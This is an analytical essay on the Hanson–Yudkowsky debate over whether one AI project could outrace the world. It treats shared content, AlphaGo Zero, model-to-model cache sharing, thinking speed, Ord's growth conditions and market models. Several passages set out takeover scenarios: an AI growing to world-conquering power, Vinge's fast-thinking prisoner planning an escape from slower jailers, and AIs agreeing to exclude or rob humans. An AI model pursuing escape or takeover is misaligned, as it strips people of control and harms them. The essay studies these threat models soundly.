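Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added factors of his own. One was how differently the competitors are built. Another, which he called recursivity, was how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea, and didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than a team of human toolmakers.

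Hanson used the list to explain why some great changes had a single winner and others did not. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other. Farming and industry spread their gains much more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily between groups. Groups that took up farming or industry late still gained a great deal, but chimpanzees could neither copy human culture nor work with humans well enough to profit from it. Yudkowsky gave a similar explanation, that chimpanzees could not acquire the useful human genes. Both men thought the gains depend on who can copy the advance, but they disagreed about whether other developers could copy improvements to an AI, as latecomers copied steam engines, or whether the improvements would stay with their originator, as human genes did.

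### Standards and accumulated knowledge

Yudkowsky's best reason for expecting improvements to stay within the project that made them was that AI projects in 2008 had almost nothing in common. Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that nearly every technology starts with widely differing designs. Inventors once built steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. As people use competing designs, they learn which work better, and a popular design becomes more attractive because others already use it. Firms then compete over small variations on the standard design, and those that stick with an unusual one tend to become marginal.

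A common standard lets developers add to one another's work. Hanson thought an AI would need an enormous amount of what he called content, and that a developer starting alone from scratch would have to rebuild all of it. Content includes facts, such as the capital of France, and anything else that helps a mind direct its attention well, such as a sense of which patterns to look for. Yudkowsky suggested that a human baby learns from raw data. Hanson replied that a baby also inherits a great deal of information about what to expect, and that parents point out what matters and tell their children a lot.

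Hanson's favourite example was Cyc, the project Lenat took up after EURISKO. Lenat had concluded that programs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge, so his staff entered common-sense facts by hand, as logical statements, hoping to give the program enough knowledge to read and learn on its own. Hanson admired the result and expected serious AI projects to import it. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in an AI with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. He argued that a chess program would play as well as before, but Cyc would have nothing to connect its symbols with the world.

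### Architecture against content

By December 2008 Hanson had decided that most of the dispute was about architecture and content. In *Wrapping Up*, he defines a system's architecture as its most important and least modular features, and its content as its small modular ones. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and most developers follow common standards, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project leaving the others behind. To pull far ahead, a project would need to find a series of powerful architectural insights by itself.

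Hanson tried to work out how many insights a lone AI would need. Suppose there are twenty, each of which doubles the system's effectiveness and makes it just capable enough to find the next. Together they improve it about a millionfold (2²⁰). Hanson thought this was "nowhere near enough". He gave no calculation, but the reason is fairly clear from the scenario he was attacking, in which an AI starts out too weak for anyone to notice and ends up able to take over the world. If it starts with a billionth of the world's total ability, a millionfold improvement brings it to a thousandth. It would need about thirty doublings to match the world, even if the rest of the world didn't improve at all.

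He also saw little sign that so many insights existed. Experienced AI researchers had told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Studies of innovation in other fields found that most of the value came from many small improvements, and that big ideas usually needed small ones to make them work. In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. An analysis valued the land in and around New York at $5.5 trillion in 2002. The land is valuable mostly because people want to be near the other people there, yet nobody has a theory of cities good enough to create the same value on an empty site. A city works because its inhabitants have got many details right, and Hanson expected minds to be similar. However, a developer can at least try to copy a program and test a thousand changes to it, which nobody can do with a city.

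Yudkowsky thought a subject could look like a mass of details because nobody understood it yet. Alchemists memorized long lists of things they could do with acid, and the work became much easier once chemists knew about atoms and molecules. He complained that Hanson was confusing the question of whether compact insights into intelligence exist with the question of how soon a group of a given size could find them. In a 2011 debate, he guessed that about ten such insights were missing.

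Hanson still held his view in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He pointed out that in every academic field the most-cited papers receive only a modest share of all citations, and that the best locomotives had improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total improvement. The locomotives are better evidence, because a much-cited paper may have made a system twice as good or hardly better at all.

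### Would AIs be able to trade what they know?

Even if content mattered as much as Hanson believed, AIs might be unable to exchange it. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky imagined two AIs seeing an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of an apple and builds further knowledge on it, so they in effect think in different languages, even if they run the same code. They could match up their concepts of an apple by looking at one together, and slowly build a common language by doing the same for other concepts. This would be even harder for two AIs of different designs.

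Yudkowsky thought the practice of the time supported his view. A programmer could get a database of recorded chess games, but not a ready-made understanding of chess to plug into a new program. It was easier to let each program learn from the examples again, and cheaper computing would make relearning easier still. He made an exception for major general algorithms, which might be well worth selling. But an AI that could understand such an algorithm and install it in itself would already be able to do AI theory, and he expected a takeoff to start before there were many AIs like that.

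Yudkowsky also argued that sharing among AIs might do people little good. Even if each AI got most of its improvements from the others, human neurons would still fire at most a few hundred times a second, and nobody could install a better algorithm in a brain. He compared people in this position to a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt any new technology. Economists usually expect even the least productive party to gain from trade by doing the work where its disadvantage is smallest, but trade takes time and effort. An AI would have little reason to spend what felt like a year explaining a problem to a person who would probably get the answer wrong. Yudkowsky thought the AIs could easily agree to exclude people altogether.

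Hanson disagreed about how easy this would be. Large economies hold together through institutions such as property rights, and AIs would need those institutions to keep the peace among themselves. An AI that joined in robbing humans would weaken the rules that protected its own property. This would deter AIs only if they couldn't draw a clear line between themselves and humans. Human legal systems have often protected one group's property while taking another's, and the difference between a person and a program would be an easy place to draw the line. Even if Hanson's case against a single runaway AI is right, people could still lose control to many AIs together.

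### AlphaGo Zero

Nine years later, Yudkowsky thought he had evidence that content mattered less than Hanson believed. Earlier versions of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had learned partly from expert human games and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned only by playing against itself. After three days it was better than any human, and it became the strongest version yet.

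Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, pointed out that the program played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go. DeepMind had pulled far ahead without buying parts from a large market of AI suppliers, and the program's design had become simpler. In about two years, Go programs had gone from being no match for professionals to being far better than any human, without improving their own code. Yudkowsky admitted that if nobody else could build such a program, it might be because of Google's special chips or DeepMind's expertise in using existing ideas.

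Hanson replied that computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. He argued that most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, so finding another would not let a team outdo the whole world economy.

Go is also unusually well suited to self-play. Its rules determine exactly what each move does and who has won, so a program can play itself millions of times and get a reliable result each time. By contrast, DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II began by imitating recorded human games. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that a machine can do without human knowledge where it can easily produce its own experience. Some AI research is like this, such as making code run faster, but testing a new training method may take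 a long and expensive run. DeepMind's lead also did not keep others out for long, because DeepMind published the method and Facebook released an open program of the same kind in 2018.

### What language models did to the argument

The development of language models supports Hanson's view on standards. Within about ten years of the debate, most of the field was using neural networks, and the transformer has since spread from text to speech and images. A developer can adapt a network that someone else trained to a new task, or connect a language model to a network that processes pictures. Developers can also average the weights of two models and get a working model that combines some of what each learned. This generally works only if both began as copies of the same trained model, so it doesn't let rival laboratories merge their systems. Laboratories still train many new models from scratch,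 as Yudkowsky would have expected.

Recent experiments come close to testing Yudkowsky's story about the apple. As a language model reads, it stores numbers for each word or piece of a word in a key-value cache, which it uses when it writes. A model from another family can't use that cache directly, so he was right that the two "think" in different languages. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, trained small networks to translate caches among three models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Given a translated cache, a model answered multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions with 95 percent of the accuracy it had when it read the text itself. It was right 57.6 percent of the time on average, against 39.1 percent with the best earlier method they tested.

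Passing a cache can work better than writing. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) translated one model's cache and added it to another's, then compared this with having the first model write an analysis for the second to read. Sharing caches gave accuracy about 3 to 5 percent higher and was two and a half times as fast. The researchers left both models unchanged and trained only the connection between them, on half a million examples. They also found that models with similar overall scores often got different questions right, so each could gain from the other.

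Shared standards make the exchange easier still. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) reports that blending the caches of two Qwen models of different sizes, without a trained translator, can give better results than either model alone. But the method requires caches with the same dimensions, and its tests covered only models that split text into the same pieces.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and each embedding model produces its own kind. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents a way to train a translator between two models' embeddings without giving both models any of the same texts. For one pair of models, a translated embedding was closest to the second model's embedding of the same text 99 percent of the time, while an untranslated one almost never was.

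One explanation is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes as the idea that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow, because they all model the same reality. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) later narrowed this claim, finding that the most robust agreement is about which things are close neighbours. For example, two models may both place apples next to pears but disagree about the distance between them.

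*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models represent their inputs in similar ways but reason about them differently. Models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from the models' shared transformer design, which further supports Hanson's view of standards. But the findings also suggest that AIs can tell each other what they have read more easily than they can pass on a way of reasoning. The cache experiments used fairly small models and transferred one model's reading of a particular text, which is much less than a skill. Developers pass on skills in other ways, such as by training one model on another's answers.

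Sharing does need a translator, as Yudkowsky said, but building one did not take the immense work he expected. People have also done most of the sharing so far, through papers, code and trained weights, so it did not depend on AIs that understood AI theory.

### What neither man expected

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's belief that an AI would have to inherit much of what people already know. But he was wrong about how an AI would acquire that knowledge. He called it "pure fantasy" that developers could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Today's models get most of their knowledge in roughly that way, from text that nobody has turned into logical statements, and the leading ones don't use Cyc.

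Yudkowsky was right about Cyc and right to doubt that each AI would master only its own field, since the leading models do many kinds of work. But he said in 2008 that he was emphatically not using neural networks, and he made fun of plans to buy a supercomputer and run the best available network on it, comparing this to hitting the problem with a really big rock. Hanson did better on this point. He wrote in 2011 that most successes in AI came when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously, which is a fair description of much of the following decade.

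Yudkowsky later wrote that he had been surprised by how little architectural complexity general systems needed and how much they improved with more computing power. He took this as a sign that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own was. He also conceded that AI might reach roughly human ability without recursive self-improvement and stay there for a while. That removes part of his original argument, in which self-improvement let a weak program overtake everyone else before they could react.

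Hanson's forecasts of timing have been less accurate. In 2008 he thought that computer copies of human brains would probably come before hand-built AI, and in 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. By 2026, AI systems were already doing part of the research at the companies that build them, while copies of human brains were still a distant prospect. He had based the forecast on the same record of slow and steady innovation as his argument about sharing, so these developments count against his method, though they don't refute the argument.

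Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson foresaw how much the leading systems would cost. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a deep insight, and Hanson imagined a wide market of firms selling one another parts. The most capable models come from a few large companies that can afford the chips, which changes the calculation about the twenty insights. A laboratory that starts with a tenth of the world's ability in AI research needs four doublings to exceed everyone else combined, provided that it can keep the improvements to itself and the others make no progress in the meantime.

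## How far faster thinking shortens the time to a better AI

How much progress the others make during a leader's four doublings depends on how long the doublings take. Subjective time measures how much thinking an agent gets done. For an AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, a week contains about 19 years of subjective time, and a three-month lead contains about 250 years. If research needed only thought, a rival three months behind would be about as far behind the leader as engineers in the 1770s were behind today's engineers.

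Training runs and experiments don't finish sooner when the AI waiting for them thinks faster. Faster thinking therefore shortens the calendar time to a better AI by less than the increase in thinking speed alone suggests, and possibly by far less.

### From cheaper researchers to faster ones

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out what would happen if AIs took over the research that makes computers cheaper. The price of computing was halving about every four years, thanks to a few thousand creative scientists and engineers. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the community would be twice as large and prices would halve in two years. Let c be the size of the whole community (1 at the start), x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers:

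dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The constant A is about 0.173, which gives the four-year halving time when c is 1. Spending buys researchers who make computing cheaper, so each dollar then buys more researchers. If the first year's spending buys a tenth as many researchers as the human community has, c reaches infinity after about 11 years. With ten times as much money it takes 4.6 years, and with a tenth as much it takes 21.5, so a hundredfold difference in spending changes the time by less than a factor of five.

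Solomonoff thought the infinity meant that the equations would break down, but he considered it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. It could then produce a century's inventions in one year. He asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in that time.

In this model, progress speeds up because there are more researchers, and doubling their number always halves the time needed. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, was more concerned with the speed of thought. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, but people can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that ran these simulations even faster to bring another change as large. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than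 his jailers. The prisoner could spend what felt like three years planning an escape while about a minute and a half passed for the jailers.

Yudkowsky gives his version in *True Sources of Disagreement*, one of the 2008 posts that he and Hanson reprint. Hanson had italicized Yudkowsky's guess that an AI could grow from unnoticeable to world-conquering within a few weeks. Yudkowsky replied that a week sounds short only to people, since a 2 GHz processor can do about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in that time. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and he saw no physical reason why a brain could not run a million times faster.

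The next day Yudkowsky added that an AI that takes off at all will probably need either fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential operations or more than 10¹⁹, because the range in between is fairly narrow. At 2 GHz this means less than six days or more than about 160 years, and in the second case some faster AI would take off first. He called this a "pretty naive version" of the argument. It treats every tenfold range of durations as about equally likely, which is reasonable only for someone who knows nothing about the steps involved. Training a large model takes weeks or months and building a chip factory takes years, so the steps we know about fall inside the range he considered unlikely.

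### Moore's Researchers

Yudkowsky also put the idea into an equation, in a post called *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Suppose the engineers who design computer chips are themselves simulated people running on the chips. When humans do the research, chip speed grows exponentially with time, s = eᵗ in suitable units. Yudkowsky assumed that speed really depends on how much subjective time the engineers have spent on research, which he called y. For human engineers, subjective time and calendar time are the same. For the simulated ones, subjective time passes at the speed of their chips:

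dy/dt = eʸ

y = −ln(C − t)

Here C is a date that depends on the starting point. Chip speed is then 1/(C − t), the same hyperbolic growth as in Bostrom's case of falling recalcitrance. If the first doubling takes 18 months, the second also takes 18 subjective months but only 9 calendar months. The third takes 4.5 calendar months, and all later doublings happen within three years of the start.

Yudkowsky used this model, which he called Moore's Researchers, to explain what he thought Engelbart's loop had lacked. He guessed that giving Intel's human engineers computers from ten years in the future might shorten the next doubling from 18 months to 17. But if the simulated engineers ran on chips six doublings ahead, their research would go 64 times as fast. They would need only about eight weeks to get past an obstacle in chip design that would take human engineers ten years of hard thought.

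The time needed to build a factory would not shrink in this way unless the builders also sped up. Yudkowsky assumed they did. In his scenario, the whole economy, including customers and investors, runs on the chips, and robots and sensors speed up at the same rate as the engineers. He wrote that if sensors and robots held research back, the equation should follow their progress instead. He also said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". Hanson objected that real employers such as Intel weigh a worker's speed against salary and experience.

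### Speed, copies and better thinking

A developer with more computing power can run the same AI faster or run more copies of it. Yudkowsky insisted that the two are different. Ten thousand researchers working for one year can't do the work of a hundred researchers working for a hundred years, although both groups put in 10,000 years of labour. Many discoveries depend on earlier ones, and the larger group has only a year to make them in order. This counts against Solomonoff's equations, which treat more researchers as equivalent to more time. Solomonoff had some doubts himself, and wrote in an afterthought that two experts in one head are better than two in one room, because people can share only what they can put into words.

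Vinge doubted that faster thinking could replace better thinking, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would arrive at any human insight. Yudkowsky didn't think it could either, and wrote that Moore's Researchers leaves out the most interesting part of the problem because its engineers never get any cleverer.

Of these advantages, the one today's models most clearly have is copying, since a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. Speed is more complicated. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, criticizes comparisons between a chip's billion ticks per second and a neuron's hundred or so firings. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token depends on the ones before it. Each token required about 200 large multiplications in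 sequence, and each multiplication took at least 100 microseconds if the chip was to work efficiently. That makes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. The essay estimates that this is about 20 words a second, against perhaps one for a person typing quickly. The model is faster, but by far less than a millionfold, and typing speed understates how fast people can think.

The limit has since risen. In August 2026, the chip company Cerebras announced in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* that its hardware could run one of OpenAI's leading models at up to 750 tokens a second, or about 300 words a second by the essay's conversion. *LLMs can be faster*, a note on the writer Gwern's website, argues that people should expect further speedups because no law of nature limits thought to human speed. On this view, AI might end up far faster than people without being much more intelligent.

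Speeding up a model much further would use hardware that could run more copies instead. An engineer who works on AI chips, commenting on the clock-speed essay, estimated that a chip with separate circuits for every connection in a model the size of GPT-3.5 could run it about a million times as fast as a brain. The chip would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an ordinary AI chip. The essay's author doubted that signals could cross so much silicon quickly enough. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build it, because slower systems that share hardware do more useful work for the money. He added that the physical world would start to limit research at much lower speeds.

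Models also think better than people in some fields, though unevenly. Better thinking can save more time than faster writing. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tests how quickly AI agents operate ordinary computer programs. In one case, an agent that reasoned more wrote more tokens but finished sooner because it called the model fewer times.

### The time that thinking can't save

Suppose a laboratory takes 100 days to get from one AI to a better one. Researchers spend 80 of those days thinking and writing code, and 20 waiting for training runs and experiments. An AI then takes over the thinking and coding.

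| Speed of thinking and coding | Thinking and coding (days) | Runs and experiments (days) | Whole cycle (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 times human | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| 100 times human | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 |
| 1,000 times human | 0.08 | 20 | 20.08 |

If thinking runs at 100 times human speed, the laboratory gets its next AI a little under five times as quickly. The cycle can't fall below 20 days, however fast the thinking, because the experiments still take that long. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that doesn't speed up limits the gain on the whole. If thinking took only 20 of the 100 days and experiments took 80, the same speed-up would save less than 20 days.

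Ultrafast, the service that runs on Cerebras's chips, generates tokens up to 14 times as fast as OpenAI's standard service. But in a Cerebras test that *Deadline / Dividend* reports, six office tasks sped up only 5.59 times, from 464.2 seconds to 83.0. If Ultrafast generated tokens 14 times as fast in that test, about 54 of the original seconds went on something else, so even instant generation would have made the tasks only 8.6 times as fast. *cua-speedrun* found that when an agent could use a computer's screen and keyboard faster, extra waiting and steps could cancel the gain.

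Ord applied the same reasoning to AI research in a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin. He thought that even instantaneous programming might not bring advanced AI much closer, because other parts of research are harder. But he found it quite plausible that AI able to do everything researchers do would lead to an intelligence explosion.

Some people think the bottleneck is the thinking itself. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) discusses a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years. If 90 percent of scientific work is routine and 10 percent consists of insights that must come one after another, speeding up only the routine work can make the whole at most ten times as fast. The paper argues that adding more agents can't shorten the chain of insights. This is a good argument about adding copies, but it is weaker when applied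 to faster thinking, because an AI that reaches each insight in a tenth of the time finishes the chain in a tenth of the time. A training run is a firmer limit because faster thinking doesn't shorten it.

### Can growth reach infinity?

The mathematics of self-improvement is very different when every round takes some time. Ord examines what it would take for an AI's ability to reach infinity at a finite date, as it does in the hyperbolic models of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. No real system would reach infinity, but such a curve may describe growth well until something stops it, and a leader whose ability follows the curve keeps widening its lead.

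Economists have a standard equation for research, which takes account of duplicated effort and of ideas getting harder to find:

dA/dt = δLᵠA¹⁻ᵝ

Here A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent φ is at most 1 and measures how well extra researchers add up. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers get only twice as much done. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If A is instead the efficiency of AI software, and AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, then doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. L therefore grows in proportion to A, and A increases at a rate proportional to A raised to the power 1 + φ − β. If φ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the power is 1.2 and A reaches infinity at a finite date in the equation, but if β is 0.7, the power is 0.8 and A grows more slowly than exponentially.

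Ord shows that this familiar equation hides a possibility. Write the growth of ability more generally as dA/dt = f(A). Growth is faster than exponential if f(A)/A increases without limit. To reach infinity at a finite date, growth must also satisfy what Ord calls the blow-up condition. The time needed to gain a small amount of ability dA is dA/f(A), so the time needed to get from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

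t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

and this integral must be finite. For f(A) = A² it is 1/A₀. For f(A) = A it is infinite, as it should be for exponential growth. But it is also infinite for f(A) = A log A, which grows faster than any exponential and never reaches infinity at any finite date. Ord thinks such growth could occur if, for example, each of A researchers contributed in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learned a little from one another. In equations of this type it is a narrow possibility, since slightly stronger or weaker returns turn it into something else.

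All these equations assume that each gain feeds back immediately. In practice, a better AI has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can do any research. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker, where the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. In AI development, each step lasts one generation time, which Ord allows to change between rounds.

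If the generation time is fixed, ability can't reach infinity at a finite date, because only finitely many rounds fit into the time before it and each adds a finite amount. Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period only if they shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on satisfy it because they total two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't, because their total grows without limit. The gains must also add up without limit, though each can be small. Ord proves that these two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for ability to reach infinity at a finite date.

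If the nth round of improvement takes 1/n of a year, ability never becomes infinite in a finite time, even if each round multiplies it by an enormous and growing factor. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, ability does become infinite in a finite time, even if each round adds only 1/n to it. Ord concludes that shrinking rounds matter more for reaching infinity than growing gains do. Growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time becomes the usual case rather than a curiosity.

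Such growth can still let a leader pull away, even though Ord's result rules out ability becoming infinite. Suppose each round takes three months and squares an AI's ability, on a scale where it starts at 2. Ability then goes 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. A follower three months behind trails by a factor of 2, 4, 16 and then 256, although the rounds never get shorter.

The kind of growth depends on how much each round adds. Ord finds it quite plausible that each round would improve ability by about the same proportion, and that generation times would shrink until they reached some minimum. Growth would speed up while the rounds were shortening, settle into a much faster exponential, and level off as ability approached a ceiling. In Moore's Researchers, if a new chip takes at least three months to make, however fast its designers think, the doublings take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and then three months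 each. Computers then get 16 times as fast every year, but a three-month lead remains a factor of two in speed.

It would be hard to tell from early data which path an AI was on. Suppose its ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. Ord points out that if this pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would not reach infinity in a finite time, though an observer might conclude that it would. The choice of measure also makes it harder to tell, because some measures can go to infinity when ability does not. The research organization METR, for example, measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI can complete. That figure could become infinite if an AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it was not infinitely capable at anything.

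### Can a better AI shorten its own experiments?

The 20 days in the example could get shorter. Ord discusses a proposal by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's paper on software. They suggest that AI systems could make each generation a little faster to train as well as more capable, so each round would be shorter than the last. The table shows how many rounds the laboratory would finish in 150 days under different assumptions, ignoring the time for thinking.

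| How long the rounds take | Infinitely many rounds in a finite time? | Rounds finished by day 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 days | No | 7 |
| A fifth shorter each time, but never under 5 days | No | 21 |
| 20/n days for the nth round, but never under 5 days | No | 25 |
| 20/n days for the nth round | No | About 1,000 |
| A fifth shorter each time, without limit | Yes, by day 100 | Infinitely many |

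The minimum length of a round matters much more to a rival than the Zeno condition, which determines whether growth could in theory reach infinity. Rounds of 20/n days fail that condition, yet the laboratory still completes about a thousand of them in five months, the last ones in under half an hour each. With a five-day minimum, the two ways of shortening rounds give almost the same result.

There are good reasons to expect shorter rounds. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, training an equally capable model on the same chips would take under seven days a year later, instead of 20. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person would have over five subjective years to plan during each 20-day wait. It might use them to find experiments that settle more questions at once or that work on smaller models.

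Some experiments speed up when the AI thinks faster. A laboratory often tests a model by having it do long tasks, so a faster model finishes the test sooner. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast* describes researchers who used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and who can now fit several rounds into a working day. Part of the 20 days in the example should therefore be counted as thinking time. However, Ultrafast speeds up running a finished model, not training a new one.

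Developers can also use their efficiency gains to train a larger model for the same 20 days instead of shortening the run, and competition gives them a reason to. Gains used to make the AI better are then unavailable to shorten the round. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, notes that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily shorten the next, and that checking whether a change has worked may require more resources over time.

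Skipping the checks is risky because an AI that thinks very fast but can't reliably tell good changes from bad ones may just accumulate bad changes sooner. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that the results of an AI agent doing machine-learning research improve predictably with both more parallel subagents and more hours. But when the researchers removed the agent's consistent hidden tests, its results got worse the longer it worked.

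Ord expects self-improvement to shorten most kinds of round substantially, until each kind reaches some minimum length. The shortest rounds also change the least. An AI can rewrite the software around its model in seconds, but if the model stays the same, Ord expects the improvements to run out soon. Training methods take months to improve, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The reply about shorter experiments therefore works against a fixed limit of 20 days, but it doesn't show that the limit can shrink towards nothing. How far it can shrink depends partly on how much computing power research needs, which people have tried to estimate from the laboratories' own figures.

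### How much time a rival has left

Suppose each round makes the laboratory's AI 20 percent better, and a rival follows the same path three months later. With 100-day rounds, the leader is less than one round ahead, and its AI is about 1.2 times as good as the rival's. With 20.8-day rounds, the leader is more than four rounds ahead, and its AI is about 2.2 times as good. Raising the speed of thought from 100 times human speed to a million times barely changes this figure. If the experiments shrink so that a round takes five days, the leader is 18 rounds ahead, and its AI is about 27 times as good.

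Copying becomes less useful for the same reason. A rival that needs 30 days to learn of an improvement and reproduce it is about a third of a round behind when rounds take 100 days, and six rounds behind when they take five. Anything that keeps the leader's rounds long therefore makes it easier for the rival to keep up. A fast AI of its own would help the rival work out what the leader had done, but the rival would still have to wait for its own training runs.

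The rival may also see less of the developer's progress, because outsiders learn most about a model when its developer releases it. With a release every six months, shortening each round from 100 days to five raises the number of rounds between releases from fewer than two to about 36. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems cause.

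Fast thinking can also help a leader before it has trained a better AI. An AI running at 1,000 times human speed could spend eight subjective years considering its response to something a rival did three days ago. Governments and courts would still move at their usual pace. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. A government that needs three months to agree on a response would then at least know whether a laboratory will finish one more generation or eighteen in that time.

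## When it pays to share advances and when to improve alone

A laboratory has to pay for chips however fast its AI thinks. It can sell its AI's services or keep the AI for its own research, and it can publish its new methods, license them, or keep them secret. Selling and publishing are separate decisions, and a laboratory may do best by selling as much as it can while publishing nothing.

### Buying hardware and writing software

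The blogger Ben Hoffman added a market to Bostrom's equation for an AI that works on itself. In Hoffman's model, an AI project can buy hardware but does best to write its own software. It divides its AI's effort between earning money for hardware and improving the software. Intelligence depends on both:

I = HᵃSᵇ

Here I is intelligence, H is hardware and S is software. The exponents a and b measure how much each contributes. If a is 0.5, for example, four times as much hardware doubles intelligence. Let u be the share of effort that goes into software, p the hardware that a unit of effort can earn, and q the software that a unit of effort can write:

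dH/dt = p(1 − u)I

dS/dt = quI

To find the best u, let E be all the work the AI has done so far, so that dE/dt = I. Once the starting stocks are too small to matter, the project has p(1 − u)E of hardware and quE of software. Putting these into the formula for intelligence gives

dE/dt = pᵃqᵇ × (1 − u)ᵃuᵇ × Eᵃ⁺ᵇ

Only the middle factor depends on u. It is largest where b/u = a/(1 − u), so the best share for self-improvement is

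u = b/(a + b)

If hardware counts for twice as much as software (a = 0.6 and b = 0.3), the project should spend a third of its effort on its own software and two thirds on earning money.

The sum a + b determines the kind of growth. If it is below 1, intelligence grows as a power of time, for example linearly at 0.5 and as the fourth power at 0.8. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, intelligence in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. A real project could not follow the equation that far because, as Ord showed, the generation time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

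The best share doesn't depend on p or q. When chips get cheaper, an hour of paid work buys more of them, but the project also ends up with more chips overall, so each extra one adds less. In this formula the two effects cancel, and Hoffman found that they still cancel if chip prices keep falling. They might not in a different formula. For example, if intelligence depended on whichever of hardware and software was scarcer, cheaper chips would be a reason to spend less time earning and more time writing software. Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) mention a related attempt to measure how well researchers and computing power for experiments can replace each other, but its findings were inconclusive.

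Falling computing prices do affect how fast the project grows. Suppose a and b are both 0.4, and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, which is about the recent rate. The project's intelligence then eventually multiplies by 2.25 each year, whereas with constant prices it would grow only as the fourth power of time. This exponential growth comes from the chip industry's falling prices, which also benefit every rival that buys chips.

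A project that stops trading gives all this up. Suppose a and b are both 0.5, p and q are both 1, and two projects start with one unit each of hardware and software. The trading project splits its effort evenly, and the solo project spends all its effort on its software. At first their intelligence grows at the same rate. After a year the trading project has reached 1.65 and the solo project 1.5, which would be hard to tell apart in practice. After four years they are at 7.4 and 3, and after ten years at 148 and 6. The solo project grows only linearly because its improved software still runs on the original hardware.

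If b were above 1, a project working by itself could reach explosive growth through software alone. Even then, a project free to trade could do at least as well, since it could always choose not to trade.

### A lone winner would still trade

Hoffman concluded that self-improvement produces a single winner only under two conditions. First, self-improvement must be the fastest route to a better AI, since a project that could improve faster by trading would advance along with the rest of the economy. Second, algorithmic progress must stay secret. If anyone can license the best algorithms, anyone with enough money can build a leading AI as soon as it would be profitable.

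By this reasoning, a lone winner would probably look much like an ordinary company from the outside. It would sell its AI's work and buy many chips, keeping only its software in-house. UberTool, by contrast, also held back its products.

If all projects have the same software, the one with the most hardware leads. When a is 0.5, a project with ten times as much hardware as its rival is about 3.2 times as intelligent. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion without the formula in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He expects that, with openness, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data, and a singleton would be less likely. Influence over advanced AI would then follow existing wealth and power more closely, because rich companies and governments can buy computers more reliably than breakthroughs.

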